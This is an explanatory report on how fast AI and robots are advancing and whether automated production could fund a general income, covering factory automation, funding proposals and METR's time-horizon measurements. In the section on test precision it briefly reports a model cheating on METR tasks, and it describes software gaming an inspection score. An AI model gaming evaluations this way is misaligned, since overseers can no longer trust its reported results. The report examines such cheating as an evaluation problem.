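# How fast AI and robots are advancing, and whether large automated production is near

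## What large automated production means and how to judge whether it is near

Large automated production would mean that factories, farms and their supply chains make a large share of a country's goods with almost no human labour. No country does this yet. People are interested in it partly because some proposals would use automated output to fund a general income, which is a regular payment or an equivalent supply of goods for every person. Whether such a scheme could work depends first on whether machines could soon make enough, with little enough labour, to support everyone, and then on its cost.

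The ambition to run a factory with machines alone dates back to at least 1985, when General Motors was building a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, under its chairman, Roger Smith. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026), the robots could not tell one car model from another and failed at fitting bumpers and painting, costs ran far over budget, and GM eventually shut the plant. Robots have improved a great deal since then, but according to the article, most factories are still far from what Smith had in mind.

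### Machines that repeat and machines that adapt

Most factory robots today are fixed automation, which repeats programmed motions in a setting that engineers have built around it. A typical example is an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. It needs no judgement, because every frame arrives in the same place at the same angle. An autonomous robot perceives its surroundings and chooses its actions without a human controlling it. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that moves goods in and out of warehouse storage, adjusts its grip for rigid items such as books and fragile ones such as a bag of sweets. Both examples are from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI. The review classifies the large majority of installed industrial robots as non-autonomous, because they follow a script or a human operator.

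A rising number of industrial robots is mostly evidence about fixed automation, because the standard definition does not require a robot to handle unfamiliar objects. ISO's *Robotics* (2021) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more programmable axes, which includes the welding arm.

Teleoperation is the remote control of a robot by a person, either to get work done or to record examples for training. An interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers then train a model on the recordings. Viewers of a robot video need to work out whether it shows the machine's skill or the operator's. When the company 1X showed its household robot Neo watering plants, for instance, Rivière and Denain judged that the robot was probably not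 acting autonomously.

The difficulty lies in manipulation and transfer. Manipulation means grasping, moving, joining or reshaping objects, such as plugging in a cable. It tolerates much less error than navigation. A robot can be ten centimetres off course and still cross a room, but the same error makes it miss a glass. Transfer means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in a robot's training. A model from the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated transfer when it folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home that was new to it. The company's robot also unlocked a lockbox and a door with keys, but this did not demonstrate transfer because the company did not show it opening any other lock.

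A lights-out factory, or dark factory, can run for long periods with nobody on the production floor. It does not need autonomous robots to do this. In *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting a dark factory"), the Xinhua reporters 武 and 洪 (2026) found hardly anyone in a machine-tool workshop in Shenyang, north-east China, at ten at night. Driverless carts brought workpieces to a row of large machining centres, and robot arms clamped them in place. The equipment maker Siemens says this way of working is easy to set up for one standard product on a fixed schedule and harder for anything else.

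A factory with no workers on the production floor may still need staff elsewhere. At an ore-processing plant that 武 and 洪 also visited, staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away. Siemens's own electronics factory in Amberg, Germany, is not lights-out, but The Economist reports that it now makes about 20 times what it made in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers, so labour per unit has fallen by some 95%.

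### A loaf of bread from field to shop

Bread is a useful product to follow because parts of its production became highly automated long before the current wave of AI. On a wheat farm, tractors and combine harvesters do nearly all the heavy work, usually with a person in the cab. The mills that turn the grain into flour can run around the clock with few or no people inside. *The Past, Present, and Future of Milling* (Donley, 2021) dates the first lights-out mill to the 1980s. Some forty years later, many plants had the option of running unmanned, but it was still not standard practice in the industry. Part of the reason may be that millers still need touch, sight, smell and hearing to set up a mill and to notice when something is wrong, as an executive at the largest US milling company told Donley.

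The bakery looks even more automated. Baking Business, a trade magazine, described a line that Flowers Foods opened in Oxford, Pennsylvania, in 2013. It makes up to 185 loaves a minute. Computers control the batching and mixing, and troughs of dough move through the fermentation room automatically. Machines then divide and shape the dough, let it rise, bake it for 22 minutes, cool it, slice it, bag it and stack the loaves in baskets. The only ingredients workers add by hand are tablets. Yet the site, which also makes cakes, employed 228 people and used another 102 workers from outside contractors to help with production, cleaning and shipping.

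Drivers take the bread to warehouses in trailers, independent distributors sell it to shops, and somebody puts it on a shelf. Flowers Foods, which has 44 bakeries, distributes most of its products through such distributors.

US food accounts show how much labour each of these stages uses. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service splits each dollar that households spend on domestically produced groceries by industry and by who receives the money. In 2023, 47.1 cents of that dollar went to pay and benefits. The last column below covers all groceries because the accounts do not break down wages for bread in this detail.

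| Stage | What machines do for a loaf | What people do | Pay per grocery dollar (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | Sow, spray, harvest | Drive, repair, plan | 2.2 |
| Mill, bakery and other food factories | Grind, mix, bake, slice, bag | Supervise, clean, fix faults | 13.3 |
| Transport and storage | Carry and hold goods | Drive, load, unload | 3.6 |
| Wholesale | Move goods, track stock | Sell, assemble orders | 6.1 |
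| Shop | Take some payments | Stock shelves, serve, clean | 15.6 |
| Farm inputs, energy, finance, advertising and the rest | Varies | Varies | 6.3 |

If every American farm and food factory ran without workers, 15.5 of the 47.1 cents would disappear, but about two-thirds of the labour cost of groceries would remain. The farm matters even less for bread. National Farmers Union's *The Farmer's Share* (2025) puts the farmer's part of a $4.49 wheat loaf at 13 cents. Automating a factory therefore leaves much of the supply chain unautomated, and even if bakeries needed no workers, most of the people who produce, transport and sell bread would keep their jobs.

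The calculation probably understates the labour involved, because the 47.1 cents mostly excludes the pay of workers who built the ovens and tractors and of foreign workers who produced imported inputs. But it may overstate how much of that labour machines would have to take over, because an automated chain could skip some of the present stages. If a driverless vehicle took bread straight from the bakery to the customer's door, much of the shop's work, such as stocking shelves, would no longer be needed. Something would still have to load the vehicle and hand over the bread.

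### Four tests

Large automated production is near only if four things are true, or soon will be: machines can do the tasks, they do them reliably and more cheaply than people, industry can build enough of the machines, and the automated part of the economy covers enough of what people consume.

In judging how much of the work is automated, the awkward tasks count as much as the central ones. The Oxford bakery had mechanised breadmaking almost completely but still needed people to clean, ship and help out. Experts disagree about how much better robots would change this. Rivière and Denain describe one view, that manufacturers have already given the repetitive work to specialised machines and kept people mainly for thinking, so more dexterous robots would automate few of the remaining jobs. The opposing view is that cheaper and more general robots would spread to the many smaller firms that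 cannot justify a custom production line. If the first view is right, progress in robot hands will increase factory output less than robot videos suggest, and progress in AI software may matter more.

Reliability has to be very high before a production line can run without people. At a device factory in Nanchang, China, four humanoids (robots with a torso and two arms) pick and place parts on a production line. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports an output of roughly 300 units an hour and a success rate above 98.5%. That rate still allows four or five failures an hour, and if each one needs a person, someone has to stay nearby. On a bread line making 11,100 loaves an hour, the same failure rate would spoil about 166 of them. Errors also accumulate along a line. If each of ten steps in a row succeeds 99% of the time, the line makes a good product only about 90% of the time.

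The cost of using a robot depends on its speed, its working hours and the expense of setting it up. Rivière and Denain estimate that autonomous robots typically work three to ten times more slowly than people, but robots can work perhaps 20 hours a day. In 20 hours, a robot at a third of human speed would do nearly seven hours of human work, close to a full shift, while one at a tenth of human speed would do two. The buyer also pays an integration cost to fit the robot into the workplace, so a robot with a low purchase price can still be expensive to use.

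The number of machines is a question about manufacturing. Automation World's *Quick Take* (2026) cites an estimate by Toyota that automating its factories could require 400,000 robots. That is almost three-quarters of all the industrial robots that the world installed in 2024, for one carmaker. Whether such a gap is large depends on the doubling time, meaning how long a growing quantity takes to double. If a country has 1% of the machines it needs, then

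1% × 2^6.6 ≈ 100%,

so it needs between six and seven doublings. With a doubling time of one year it gets there in under seven years, and with a doubling time of five years it takes 33. The starting point matters much less than people tend to expect. What matters is whether growth keeps its pace, and shortages of parts, energy or buyers can slow it at any point.

Coverage is the test that people enthusiastic about factories most easily overlook. According to USDA Economic Research Service's *Many industry groups contribute value to the U.S. food system*, restaurants and other food services received 38.6 cents of the average American food dollar in 2024, and food processing received 16.1. Farms added 6.7 cents, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Dollar* (2026). Food is a physical product, yet the largest share of spending on it goes to a service. Households also pay for housing,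 health care and schooling, none of which is made on a production line. How much of this automation would have to cover depends on what a general income is supposed to buy, because guaranteeing groceries and household goods would take much less automation than guaranteeing a standard of living.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A demonstration shows that something is possible at least once, under that day's conditions. The Robot Olympics is a set of household challenges for robots. Its creator told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do, because within months they completed tasks he had expected to require a sense of touch. This was real progress, but Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts, averaged over the tasks, which is far too unreliable for a production line.

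A pilot puts the robot to real work on a small scale, often with engineers close by. The four humanoids in Nanchang are best classed as a pilot, although CGTN describes a mass-production line. Routine deployment starts when customers use the machine because it pays. Rivière and Denain grade tasks on a similar scale, with three laboratory levels followed by pilot deployment and production deployment. The top two levels are hard to tell apart. They place the picking of varied goods at the top level, yet Vulcan was officially still in a test phase a year before they wrote, and the box-unloading robot that supports the same grade needs an employee to bring it to the right spot. Even routine deployment proves a robot useful only in the place where it is used, so success in a warehouse designed around robots is weak evidence that they would be useful on a building site.

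Tests of AI software, by contrast, cover work on a computer, which makes them relevant to the planning, design and supervision that people still do in automated plants. Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that progress on tests built from economically valuable digital tasks would accompany real usefulness, but that the tasks were too self-contained to indicate full automation.

National accounts include information that trials miss, because they record how much a whole economy produces and how much labour it uses. However, they are slow, and they do not show why output per worker has risen. Figures from robot makers are evidence about prices and how many machines industry can build, but not about what the machines do after delivery. An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions, so debate about a model should focus mostly on those assumptions. Surveys record what experts expect,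 and the best check on those expectations is how accurate earlier ones were.

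## How much automated output a general income would need

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, a maker of cars and humanoid robots, has made the largest promise. In April 2026 he called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" through federal cheques as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) quotes his post, which also predicts no inflation because the supply of goods and services would grow much faster than the supply of money. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports that when other users asked how everyone could afford luxuries, Musk replied that anyone who wanted a penthouse could have one, since output would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy". Taken literally, that means at least a hundredfold increase. By December he was promising a "universal epic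 income" within five to ten years. Gioino (2026), in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income*, notes that Musk has not explained who would pay for it, and that the robots behind the promise entered production only in October.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has published a plan with numbers in it. Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund that would take 2.5% of the market value of large companies each year, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, in dollars. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly distribution. Altman valued US companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, assumed that both would double within a decade, and subtracted 15% because the tax itself would lower asset prices. That gives

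($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 × 0.025 = $3.4 trillion a year,

or roughly $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. Surprisingly little of this depends on AI. Altman took the doubling of company values from the average of the past century, and with no doubling at all the same tax would pay about $6,800. It is a heavy tax, though. For a company worth 25 times its annual profit, 2.5% of market value equals 62.5% of that profit. The company could pay in new shares and keep its cash, but its existing owners would hold a smaller part of it every year.

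More recent proposals keep the idea of public ownership. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), whose ideas the company calls "early and exploratory", includes a Public Wealth Fund that could pay investment returns directly to citizens. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI does not say where the fund's money would come from. However, The Decoder lists corporate taxes on AI earnings and higher capital gains taxes for top earners among the paper's other recommendations. Anthropic made a smaller commitment in October 2026, putting 5% of its shares into a fund that might make "direct distributions to specific populations", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

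Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026 with a bill to give the public half of the largest US AI companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Sanders expects the $7 trillion fund to earn a 5% dividend and pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026). Many general income proposals aim for about $1,000 a month. Paying that to every adult would take a fund of about $64 trillion at the same 5%. Dividends from half of the AI industry, at mid-2026 valuations, would therefore be far too small to support a general income.

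### Taxing profits or making goods cheap

A government can tax or own automated firms and pay out the proceeds in cash. Altman and Sanders take this approach, as does *Welfare Without Taxation* (2018), which proposed to fund a basic income from the revenue of AI-driven production instead of taxes. The other approach is to supply goods directly, or so cheaply that a small payment is enough. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* interprets Musk's idea as a version of this, in which robots make so many goods that everyone can afford a good life.

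Falling prices help the second route and can undermine the first. Suppose a factory sells toasters for $20. Each one costs $19 to make, including $8 of wages, so the profit is $1. The factory then replaces the $8 of wages with $2 of machine costs. If the price stays at $20, profit rises to $7, and a government that takes a third of profits collects $2.33 per toaster instead of 33 cents. But if rival factories also automate and competition pushes the price down to $14, profit falls back to $1 and tax to 33 cents, while buyers save $6. Automation saves $6 per toaster in both cases, but the same money can't both fund government payments and lower prices.

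The government could still raise money with a sales tax, although a $6 tax would put the toaster back at $20. Land may be better to tax, because nobody can make more of it. If goods become cheap, households will probably spend some of the savings competing for well-placed homes, and a land tax would capture part of the resulting rise in land values. The government would also need to replace lost revenue. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in about four-fifths of US federal revenue, much of it from wages.

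Cheap production also does not ensure that everyone receives the goods. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, pointed out in the Washington Examiner's *AI leaders suggest 'optional' work on horizon* (2025) that the abundance proposals leave open who the robots work for, who powers them and who maintains them. Prices would not necessarily all fall together. *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* calls Musk's prediction of no inflation possible but "oversimplified, wishful thinking".

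Falling prices also make it harder to decide how large the payment should be. A fixed sum buys more as goods get cheaper, but *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a fixed payment would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggests tying it to total output or total capital. A person on a fixed $12,000 could buy more manufactured goods every year and still become less able to compete for housing.

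### The cost for the United States

Paying $1,000 a month to about 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or 11% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2024. The table compares this with what factories and farms produced that year. Its figures are rounded and based on the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's national accounts and the Department of Agriculture's farm accounts. Value added is what an industry sells minus what it buys from other industries.

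| 2024 | Trillion dollars | Dollars per adult per month |
|---|---|---|
| General income of $1,000 a month | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| Value added of manufacturing | 2.9 | about 910 |
| Value added of farms | 0.2 | about 60 |
| Pay and benefits in manufacturing | 1.35 | about 425 |
| Pay of hired farm workers | 0.05 | about 15 |

Even if the government took everything that US factories and farms add to the economy, it would therefore still fall slightly short. It could not take all of it, because value added already covers wages, wear on machines and owners' profits. Automation can free up at most the wages, minus the cost of the machines that replace the workers. Wages in factories and farms come to about $440 a month per adult. If the machines cost half as much as the workers, that leaves $220 a month.

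Even that $220 is only existing wealth redistributed if the factories make the same quantity of goods as before. A factory worker whose pay and benefits came to about $100,000 a year would lose all of it and get back around $2,600. The country becomes richer only if the machines produce more than the workers did, or if the displaced workers do other useful work. This is easy to miss in proposals to distribute the saved wages.

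A general income would be easier to fund if automation spread beyond factories and farms. Employee pay is about half of all US income, so a general income costing 11% of GDP would equal about 22% of all pay. Machines that cost nothing would have to take over that share of the country's paid work, measured by wages, to free up enough money. If they cost half as much as people, they would have to take over 44%. Most paid work is in offices, shops, hospitals and schools, so AI software could matter more to funding a general income than robots on production lines.

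Household spending has the same pattern. In the 2024 national accounts, services made up about two-thirds of consumer spending, with housing and utilities at about 18% of the total and health care services at about 17%. These figures include the rent homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes and the medical bills that insurers and governments pay, so they do not match what households pay directly. If the price of every physical good fell by half, the cost of everything Americans consume would fall by only about 16%.

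Automated factories could still lower the cost of some services. They could make parts for houses, and Altman imagines robots building a house from materials mined on the spot. But he assumes that the occupant already owns the land, which is a large part of the cost of a home in an expensive city. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Musk repeated the prediction of universal high income at the White House in September 2026, it came with a promise of better health care for all. Factory output alone would not deliver that, because health care depends more on AI that can diagnose patients and robots that can nurse them.

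Guaranteeing food alone would cost about a third as much as the general income, since Americans spend about $1.1 trillion a year on groceries. But farm and food-factory pay accounts for only 15.5 cents of each grocery dollar, so automating all of that work would save at most about $170 billion a year, before paying for the machines.

### Nayebi's capability threshold

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to calculate how capable AI must be before its profits could fund a payment of this size. The paper first appeared in 2025. In its revised version, Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, starts from a standard growth model in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest:

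Y = A × [(γα)^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1−α)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, A is general efficiency, K is the services of machines and software, and L is labour. The share of tasks that machines can do, α, stays fixed at 42%, and AI creates no new jobs. AI capability, γ, equals 1 for automation before AI. ρ is negative, which means automated and human tasks are poor substitutes for each other. For example, a hospital with extremely productive laboratory machines still needs nurses, whose work becomes relatively more valuable.

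The government then collects part of the income that goes to automated capital. The payment is affordable when

public share × (1 − cost share) × automated income as a share of GDP ≥ 11%.

Nayebi sets the public share at 14.5%, an estimate of the effective federal corporate income tax rate. The cost share, which covers computing, energy, safety and compliance, is 60%, based loosely on outside estimates of OpenAI's costs. With these values, γ has to reach about 5.6, which Nayebi describes as 5.6 times today's automation productivity. This threshold ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 as the cost share varies, and from 4.9 to 6.4 as the assumption about substitution varies. If the public share rises to one-third, the threshold drops to 3.2, with a range of 2.4 to 4.4. For a smaller payment worth 5% of GDP, or about $450 a month per adult, the threshold is 3.3 at the current public share.

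On Nayebi's central assumptions, no level of AI capability could fund the payment at today's public share of 14.5%, which is a serious problem for the figure of 5.6. The government would receive 14.5% of the 40% of automated income that remains after costs, or 5.8% of all automated income. Raising 11% of GDP this way would require automated income of about 190% of GDP, and no part of a country's income can be larger than the whole. The threshold of 3.2 is possible, but it requires automated capital to receive 83% of GDP.

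γ is also a doubtful measure of productivity. Because ρ is negative, raising γ in the production equation reduces total output if machines and labour stay the same. Raising γ mainly moves income from workers to the owners of machines. The figure of 5.6 is therefore not comparable with, say, how much faster an AI completes a programming task.

These problems strengthen Nayebi's main conclusion that what the government can collect matters at least as much as what AI can do. The model also formalizes the toaster example. When a few firms dominate the AI market, they earn large profits that a government could tax, and competition shrinks those profits. Nayebi does not treat this as an argument for monopoly, since concentrated markets can harm the public in other ways. The 14.5% is also a narrow starting point, because it leaves out sales taxes, land taxes and taxes on shareholders.

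### Ten times today's physical output

A much higher target is to give everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new kinds of goods that cheap production would make accessible. He does not show the calculation, but the number is plausible. GDP per person in the United States is about three and a half times the world average after adjusting for prices. If a wealthy American consumes three times as much as an average one, the world would need about ten times its present output. By the same reasoning, giving everyone in the United States that living standard would take about three times the country's present output. Both increases are far below Musk's figure of several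 orders of magnitude.

Tenfold growth is a little over three doublings, and Binder thinks a fully automated economy could grow that much within a decade or so. This assumes AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work of humans at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to it. Binder also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors building robots and automated factories would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. If so, cheap goods would be scarcest early in the transition, when the first displaced workers might already need them. The investment boom might help these workers by creating extra factory jobs for a while.

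### Whether a surplus is visible yet

If automation were already producing a large surplus, output per hour of work should be rising unusually fast, but it is not. US output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026). This growth is faster than in the 2010s but close to the average since the late 1940s, and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

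The division of income has changed more noticeably. In the same quarter, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half. We would expect the share to fall if machines were replacing workers, but other causes could also lower it.

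Neither figure measures the effect of AI alone. Output per hour also rises when firms buy ordinary equipment, when low-productivity businesses close, or when demand grows faster than hiring. The workers' share was falling long before today's AI existed, and it depends on profit margins, rents and self-employment as well as automation. Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, the value that capital loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Computers depreciate quickly, so a data-centre boom can lower the workers' share even if no machine takes over a job. Some of the AI profits in the accounts come from selling chips and computing power to other firms. These profits are evidence of investment in AI, but not yet of a surplus from using it.

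### What existing output could already pay for

One objection to this argument is that rich countries do not need to wait for automation. A payment costing 11% of GDP is expensive, but the present US economy produces enough to fund it. US taxes at all levels of government come to about a quarter of GDP, compared with about a third in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and well over 40% in France and Denmark. Adding 11 percentage points would still leave US taxes below those of France and Denmark. The net cost is also smaller than the full $3.2 trillion, because someone who pays $12,000 more in tax and receives $12,000 is no better or worse off.

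The objection is right about a modest income. Five years of 2.1% productivity growth would raise output by about 11% if people worked the same hours, so the country could even fund the payment from that growth if it gave up other uses of it. It has not done so mostly because of politics, and better machines would not change that. Gardels notes that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares, so most of the profits from automation would go to them without new taxes or public ownership.

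Production still limits how large the income can be. The economy now depends on most adults working, and both the payment and the taxes that fund it could lead some of them to work less. If $1,000 a month led a few people to cut their hours, the loss of output would be small. A payment large enough for most people to live on comfortably without a job might shrink the output that funds it, unless machines could take over the work.

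## Tests of AI software

Progress in AI software could matter more to a general income than progress in robots. The best-known measure of this progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). Most people can picture an hour of an expert's work, so a time horizon is easier to understand than a score of 70% on a test they don't know.

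### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to many hours. Each task comes with everything needed to do it, and a computer can score the result.

To find out how long people take, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. According to the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, so a single slow worker has less effect than in an ordinary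 average.

Next, an AI agent, which is a model with tools for running code and using a computer, attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how reviewers then look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as

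P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is 50%. P is 80% when t = h × (1/4)^(1/b). For example, if b is 1 and the 50% horizon is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours.

On the same curve, the AI would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. This matters for factories, where a 1% failure rate can be too high. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The five-minute figure only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

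A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent takes to do them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent can succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours when METR first tested it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

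### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. From then until early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR revised its method, adding 73 tasks and more than doubling the number that take people eight hours or longer. *Time Horizon 1.1* found a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. With the old tasks, the doubling time for the same period was 165 days, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

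| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6, and the rest are from the January revision. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. By then the tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

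On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a longer and harder set of tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. A working week is more than seven times the horizon of Opus 4.5, the leading model a year earlier, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

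People disagree about how long this pace can last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, expects slower growth to return once reinforcement learning, the training method behind many recent gains, uses a large share of computing budgets. AI could also speed up its own development. METR looked for this effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

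### How precise the horizons are

The intervals in the table are wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the January collection take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. In the November collection, most of the human times are estimates.

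Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than they affect the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, for example, every model's horizon is halved, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. At the recent pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about five months, so an error of that size would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by only about five months. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to better people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler did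 not have the data to test for this.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may have made the trend since 2023 look faster than it was. But this can't explain the more recent growth from a horizon of one hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, because all of that growth was above 30 minutes.

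Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. In June 2026 METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. An automated factory would have a similar problem if it rewarded software for a good inspection score and the software found a way to raise the score without improving the product.

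### From test tasks to real work

A more serious weakness is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a definite end, and success does not depend on colleagues, customers or years of familiarity with a project. METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer on a task than someone who already knows the code. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person assesses the whole result than when the work only has to pass automated tests.

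A solution passes SWE-bench, a widely used test built from real software problems, if the program then behaves correctly in automated tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a shared project, would reject about half of the passing solutions, for reasons such as poor code quality or ignoring the project's conventions. In October 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades whether a maintainer would accept the change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1% on this test, the best in its comparison.

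A coding agent that succeeds half the time can still be very useful if someone reviews its work, since reading a change usually takes less time than writing one. It is much less useful in a factory with no engineers on duty, because about half of the changes that reach the machines would be ones a careful engineer would have rejected.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well the company's agents do work that its own researchers give them. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents.

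A 46% success rate on real work that takes two to four hours corresponds to a 50% horizon, in METR's terms, of roughly three hours. METR's November results put the horizon on test tasks at a working week. If that figure also refers to 50% success, it is about 13 times as long as the horizon on real work. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon on test tasks grows 13-fold in a little over a year.

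The key question is whether AI's progress on real work is following the same curve with a delay or falling further behind. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is falling further behind. Naam estimates that the horizon on real work at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

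These ratios are probably less reliable than they look. Naam did not have METR readings for the same models and inferred them from a general index of AI capability. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15% of the requests from researchers were impossible or badly specified, an AI that did 90% of the others would succeed only 77% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend. Still, data from real work is better evidence about jobs than a test with automatic scoring, and it suggests that METR's horizons are too long to use as a forecast of what AI can do in a workplace.

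Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. METR's November tests included a few tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs good enough to use (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But METR rated the best attempt, by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

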